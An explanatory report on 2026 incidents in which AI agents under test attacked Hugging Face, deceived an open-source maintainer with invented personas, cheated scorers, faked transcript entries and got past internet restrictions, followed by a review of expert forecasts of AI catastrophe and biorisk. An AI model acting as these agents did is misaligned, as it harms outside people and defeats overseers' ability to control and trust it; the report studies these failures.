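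A faulty test explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company. The transcripts show that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most joined anyway. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, but not its claim that the AI was just completing a task. The evidence therefore strongly supports the explanation that the agents pursued their assigned goal, a passing score, too far.

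There is also some evidence that agents wanted to help one another, although no instruction told them to. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would be less willing to make such sacrifices, although many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers".

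This inclination probably came from training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents were also helping one another with assigned tasks of the same kind, which looks more like a misapplied habit than an ambition of their own. But OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

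The evidence about why the agents acted is weaker than the evidence about what they did. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs, so the basic facts don't depend on OpenAI. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis of the agents' reasoning to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents (the unreleased research model powered the rest), and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. These entries were small and obvious, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

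The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the test, so the incident doesn't show that agents usually behave like this. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused and described what another was doing as malicious.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Two weeks later, AISI had an incident in its own tests. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

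| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about one run in five, but this rate is a poor guide to its general behaviour. One agent carried out most of the activity, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

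In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. However, AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

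AISI's set-up contributed to what happened. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and did not monitor the test live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

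AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the challenge and found no evidence that they had a goal of their own, so the agents had again pursued an assigned goal too far. AISI could not establish when the main agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the exercise was fictional. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the game, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real. The behaviour would still be dangerous, because the maintainer was a real person.

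Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts for powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is hard to believe of AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, whose report is mostly about its own mistakes.

AISI has since tested the behaviour in simulation. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is the best evidence that the problem was not a single accident, and it suggests that the newer model was more likely to act beyond its task.

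### Other breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, says the agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to achieve their tests' objectives. The Anthropic cases therefore seem to have involved both a faulty set-up and agents that pursued an assigned goal too far, as the other cases did.

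An OpenAI agent also gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists this among the incidents that preceded OpenAI's restrictions. Any of the three causes could explain why the agent did it.

### Comparison with loss of control

The two best-documented incidents had some features of loss of control, a state that people have no clear way to reverse.

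| Feature | Hugging Face | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action | Against a real company | Against real people and a real software project |
| Coordination | Hundreds of agents, some directing the rest | Agents reused what earlier ones had left behind |
| Persistence | Five days, on a board that appeared two days after OpenAI replaced the server | Three days |
| Lasting independence | None: the attack faded when runs ended | None: the agents stayed in AISI's test environment |
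| Failed shutdown | No sign of one, but OpenAI did not try to stop the attack while it was happening | None: AISI ended every run within about an hour |

These incidents lacked the features that would make a loss of control permanent. The agents could not keep running without their developers' computers. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials the agents had been using, some simply decided to wait or told the board that a login no longer worked.

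No shutdown failed in either case, but this is less reassuring in OpenAI's case than in AISI's. OpenAI could have stopped its agents for more than a week, but nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face until it was over, so nobody tested whether the agents would have resisted being stopped.

### Self-replication in the laboratory

To become independent of its developer, an AI system would probably have to copy itself to computers that the developer doesn't control. Evaluators break this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, and test models on each one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, found that the success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%.

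As with the steps of an attack, the chances multiply, so an agent with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. A closed model would have to steal its own weights from a company that guards them, which is probably much harder than the other steps. An open-weight model wouldn't need to do this. The copies would also have to survive once people started looking for them.

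When AISI published the report in December 2025, it had seen signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments, and no model had behaved harmfully or spontaneously in its tests, Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. Seven months later, AISI was investigating 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. None of these involved self-replication, but an agent that creates accounts and leaves instructions for its successors is using some of the skills that self-replication would require.

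### Models that notice they are being tested

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way under test as it would elsewhere. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had named the institute, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research history, despite measures meant to prevent this. At Hugging Face, the agents knew which test they were taking and had read the paper that described it.

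When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can understate or overstate how often it overreaches in real tasks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model overreaches in 10% of real tasks and recognises 80% of tests. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, evaluators will see it overreach in only 2% of all tests and think it five times safer than it is. But if it treats the tests it recognises as a game and overreaches in 30% of them, evaluators will see it overreach in 26% of all tests and think it more than twice as dangerous as it is. In practice, evaluators would not know which case they were in.

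Cheating distorts scores too. In July, AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had examined for cheating in cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A low rate of cheating is a poor guide to how serious the worst case will be. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, yet Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took nearly all the actions in AISI's incident.

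Capability tests are still useful, but mainly when a model succeeds, because it can't demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it cheats. Successes that evaluators have checked for cheating, such as the takeovers of AISI's simulated networks, therefore remain good evidence. A failure could now mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it deliberately underperformed. This ambiguity matters most for models that developers rate below a danger threshold.

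### Pauses and new rules

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and barred its researchers from using the model. In August the company began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz, the company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

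Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and suspended all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

Later that month OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at reporting its work to users. Stanciuc reports that it was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. Calling off a release costs a company sales, so it is better evidence of real concern than a statement would be. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

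AISI also changed its tests. It promised to justify internet access in its cyber ranges case by case instead of granting it by default, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Zero Energy tests, which AISI reported in December, gave the agents no internet access. Removing access protects outsiders but makes the tests less like a real attack.

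### Engineering failures or early warnings

Many facts support the view that these were engineering failures. Evaluators had told agents to hack, removed the filters that would normally stop them and, in several cases, set impossible tasks. OpenAI had let thousands of agents share a server and had not acted on clear alarms. All of these faults have ordinary remedies, such as separate accounts and live monitoring. AISI has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reports.

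Those who see the incidents as early warnings reply that better engineering would have contained the agents without changing what they were willing to do. The agents at OpenAI recognised that the attack was wrong and carried on. Agents at AISI deceived strangers even when an honest solution was available. Similar incidents occurred within months of each other at three organisations, which had different set-ups and used models from two developers. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

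The engineering view correctly explains how the agents got out and what would have limited the damage. But the evidence so far goes against its implication that incidents should become rare once evaluators repair their tests. Agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's July repairs, and another agent got past its restrictions in September. An agent that is better at finding gaps also leaves evaluators less room for ordinary mistakes. Still, the evidence supports a narrower fear than some advocates of the early-warning view express. The agents were ready to break rules for the sake of a task, and in OpenAI's case for one another, but none of the evidence shows a lasting plan to escape human control.

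## Expert surveys, forecasts and their record

No AI-assisted attack is known to have killed thousands of people, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Records of misuse and incidents therefore can't show how often such disasters happen, so any estimate of the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic has to rely on people's judgement. Experts can weigh test scores, laboratory trials and the history of terrorism against one another, which no formula does well, but they can also all make the same mistake.

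Analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limitation of current risk analysis and proposes combining scenario writing with probability estimation.

Researchers collect expert judgement in several ways. In a Delphi study, which SaferAI used for its cyber risk models, experts answer anonymously so that senior people don't sway the rest. Between rounds, they read one another's reasons. This clears up disagreements that come from misreading a question, though it may also draw people towards a shared error. In a conditional forecast, experts estimate how likely a harm would be if AI reached a stated ability, which separates the question about AI from the question about the rest of the world. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what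 led to it. This helps them find weak points, but a vivid story can seem more probable than it is.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

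The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds countermeasures specific to AI, then assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least \$100 billion in financial losses, or damage of similar scale to things like democracy and privacy.

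| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

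"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks by people using AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems with skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the cause is a person, the system's own goals or an accident. A biological weapon designed with AI would fit both categories.

The order of the five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. A ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also look different. The experts put that chance at about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, well above their figure for false information. False information is presumably in the top five because they were surer that it would do at least moderate harm.

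The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new countermeasures. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But they overlap, and if they all amounted to the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as about 21%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure and warn against inferring a high one.

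The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than \$10 million, so by their standard a million deaths are about a hundred times as bad as a loss of \$100 billion. An expert who imagined a financial crash and one who imagined a pandemic could both answer "20%" despite having quite different views of the future.

### Where the experts split

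The study's percentages are averages, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and the other two say 70%, the average is 18%, although the typical expert says 5%. This matters because the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The experts disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power, which have no historical record to base estimates on, than about familiar harms such as cybercrime.

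The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Better evidence could settle who is vulnerable, but disputes about responsibility are partly about values.

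When asked to name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 26.8% of experts included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the experts' lists. Even the most common concern was missing from nearly three-quarters of the lists, so the experts did not agree on what to fear most.

The choice of respondents probably pushed the estimates upwards. People who study AI risks professionally are more likely than others to think them serious, and some volunteered for the survey. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 took part. Respondents rated only their own subjects, which draws on their knowledge but may strengthen this bias. For example, at most 34 people supplied the estimate that environmental harm has a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with countermeasures.

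Skilled forecasters usually give lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from earlier tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, which explains much of the difference. The Delphi study is best read as a list of what specialists take seriously, because its percentages depend too much on the definitions and the panel to serve as measurements of risk.

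### What an AI virologist would do to the risk of an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Anyone who gave exactly these two answers must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of gaining those abilities by 2028, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

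Most respondents did not expect AI to outperform people on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so when they answered or did so soon afterwards. Taken literally, the forecast therefore implied that the yearly risk was five times as high as the experts had thought.

A later survey casts doubt on that inference. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that FRI questioned 77 people after August 2025, when AI's virology results were public. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different and the question slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost \$1 trillion. Still, if matching the virologists made an epidemic five times as likely, the second panel's estimate should have been higher.

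One explanation is that people who imagine a future breakthrough also imagine much else changing with it, so the breakthrough seems less important when it turns out to be a high score on a written test. Another is that the second panel did not know about the result or did not trust it. Either way, 1.5% is a poor estimate of today's risk.

Individual estimates also varied widely despite the agreement on 0.3%. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an epidemic at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times.

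*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. It estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic, so the estimate depends mostly on a small chance of a catastrophe. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

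The experts were more hopeful about countermeasures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline. First, developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against users who try to trick them. Second, the major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Keeping weights private is the weak part of this plan, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months.

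### A pre-mortem for AI-enabled terrorism

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine the first major terrorist attack made possible by AI and ask which mistakes would have led to it. The paper, published in October by Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

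A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that these thresholds resemble those in some frontier AI laws.

In the interview, Casper predicts that a very large attack will probably come from an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He considers the safeguards on closed models strong when a company uses all of them well. But he says anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that other users have stripped of their safeguards. Removing the safeguards from a new open model costs at most a few thousand dollars.

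An attack that used a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction only if somebody had defined "well-protected" beforehand. Otherwise, a successful attack would look like proof that the safeguards were poor, and nothing could disprove the prediction. Investigators would also need to identify the model, which is difficult if the attacker ran it on his own computer.

Casper gives no deadline when he says "something's eventually going to happen", and no probability when he speaks of "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now". He also suggests that an open-weight model may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. This is a much better forecast because evaluators can test it, but it concerns capability and could come true without any attack.

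The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks also leaves out the kind of terrorism for which AI's help is best documented. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had been using AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. These are recollections, and nobody knows how many attacks would have gone differently without AI. But they fit *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, in which the think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Many small improvements could kill a lot of people without producing a recognisable "first major event".

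The expert sources are also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Casper is one of the Delphi study's many authors, and FRI ran both surveys on epidemics. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

### Official warnings

Saudi Arabia's ambassador said at the United Nations in mid-2026 that terrorists were becoming better at using new technologies to recruit, raise money and plan attacks. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published tests of 27 models the same week. About a third of the 2,339 responses gave meaningful help beyond what a normal web search would easily find. Describing an identical request as "research" raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

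On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published the results of a similar test. Its investigators asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to plan terrorist attacks, and each one came up with a plan that the office considered viable. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of mass-casualty attacks. In December, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reconsider their cyber risks.

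Some of these warnings rest on useful tests of what models write, but those tests don't measure whether a terrorist could carry out a model's plan or would have succeeded without it. The warnings seldom include a probability or a date, so they are hard to prove wrong. Officials also get far more blame for failing to warn of an attack than for warning of one that never comes. For both reasons, official warnings are better evidence of which threats governments are preparing for than of how likely those threats are.

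### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people vary by decades, partly because they refer to different things. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although the two events sound much the same. A year earlier, the first date had been 2060. Because the forecasts shifted by 13 years in one year and differ by 69 years depending on the wording, they can't be relied on to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

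Loose wording also affects forecasts of harm. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer of 135 people to the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was at one point 75%. A malfunction counts if it kills at least 100 people or does \$1 billion of damage. The 75% estimate looks far more alarming than the Delphi study's figures, but the threshold for deaths is 10,000 times lower, and a fault in trading software might count. Paul Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months has a clear deadline but no number. Some readers will take it to mean 5% and others 40%, and neither reading would be proved wrong if nothing happened.

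### The record so far

A few forecasts have now met reality.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people on the virology test | After 2030 | By 2025 |
| AI solves AISI's hardest cyber range | Not with any model released in 2026 | Two models had done so by 1 December 2026 |
| Novices with AI complete the three core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Novices with only the internet complete them | 12% | 6.6% |
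| Terrorists use weapons of mass destruction after 2001 | A serious danger of mass casualties | Crude weapons that killed few people |

Forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do and overestimated how much harm, or progress towards harm, would follow. Parry and colleagues likewise note that benchmark scores have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Forecasters can underestimate how quickly models will improve and still overestimate how likely they are to lead to harm. A test score depends on the model alone, but harm also requires somebody who wants to cause it, has the materials, follows the advice correctly and escapes detection.

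The laboratory forecast is the most informative because FRI collected it before the results were known. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% for novices with AI and 8% for those without. The 17 virologists did worst, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because people who do these tasks every week forget how hard they once were. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that skilled forecasters predict more accurately than subject experts. It is still a reason to be careful with the Delphi study, which chose its panel for subject knowledge.

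The fears after 2001 show that harm can be overestimated. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says American leaders were so preoccupied with terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction that the country invaded Iraq, which turned out not to have such weapons. The article takes the present danger more seriously because AI and synthetic biology could give terrorists abilities that earlier groups lacked, and because the alarm comes from the AI industry instead of politicians. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is weak, since companies that warn about their products' power are also advertising it.

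The record also doesn't justify assuming that harm will always lag behind capability. Both overestimates in the table concern weapons that somebody has to make by hand. In hacking, an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself, so the gap between a model's abilities and actual harm is smaller. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted in 2018 that AI would make tailored phishing cheap. Some warnings may also have prevented the harm they predicted, because developers and DNA suppliers responded to them.

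There will be little evidence for a long time of how accurate forecasts of the worst harms are. For example, ten years without a human-caused epidemic would barely help to tell whether the yearly chance of one was 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher.

Forecasts of intermediate results can be proved wrong much sooner. After learning the outcome of the laboratory trial, FRI's panel lowered its median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. It also predicted that if researchers repeated the trial, 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks using 2026 models, and 11% using 2030 models. Half of the panel's answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a trial of that size. The panel had overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial and may now be relying too heavily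 on its result, since newer models no longer make many of the older models' mistakes. The panel said its estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.
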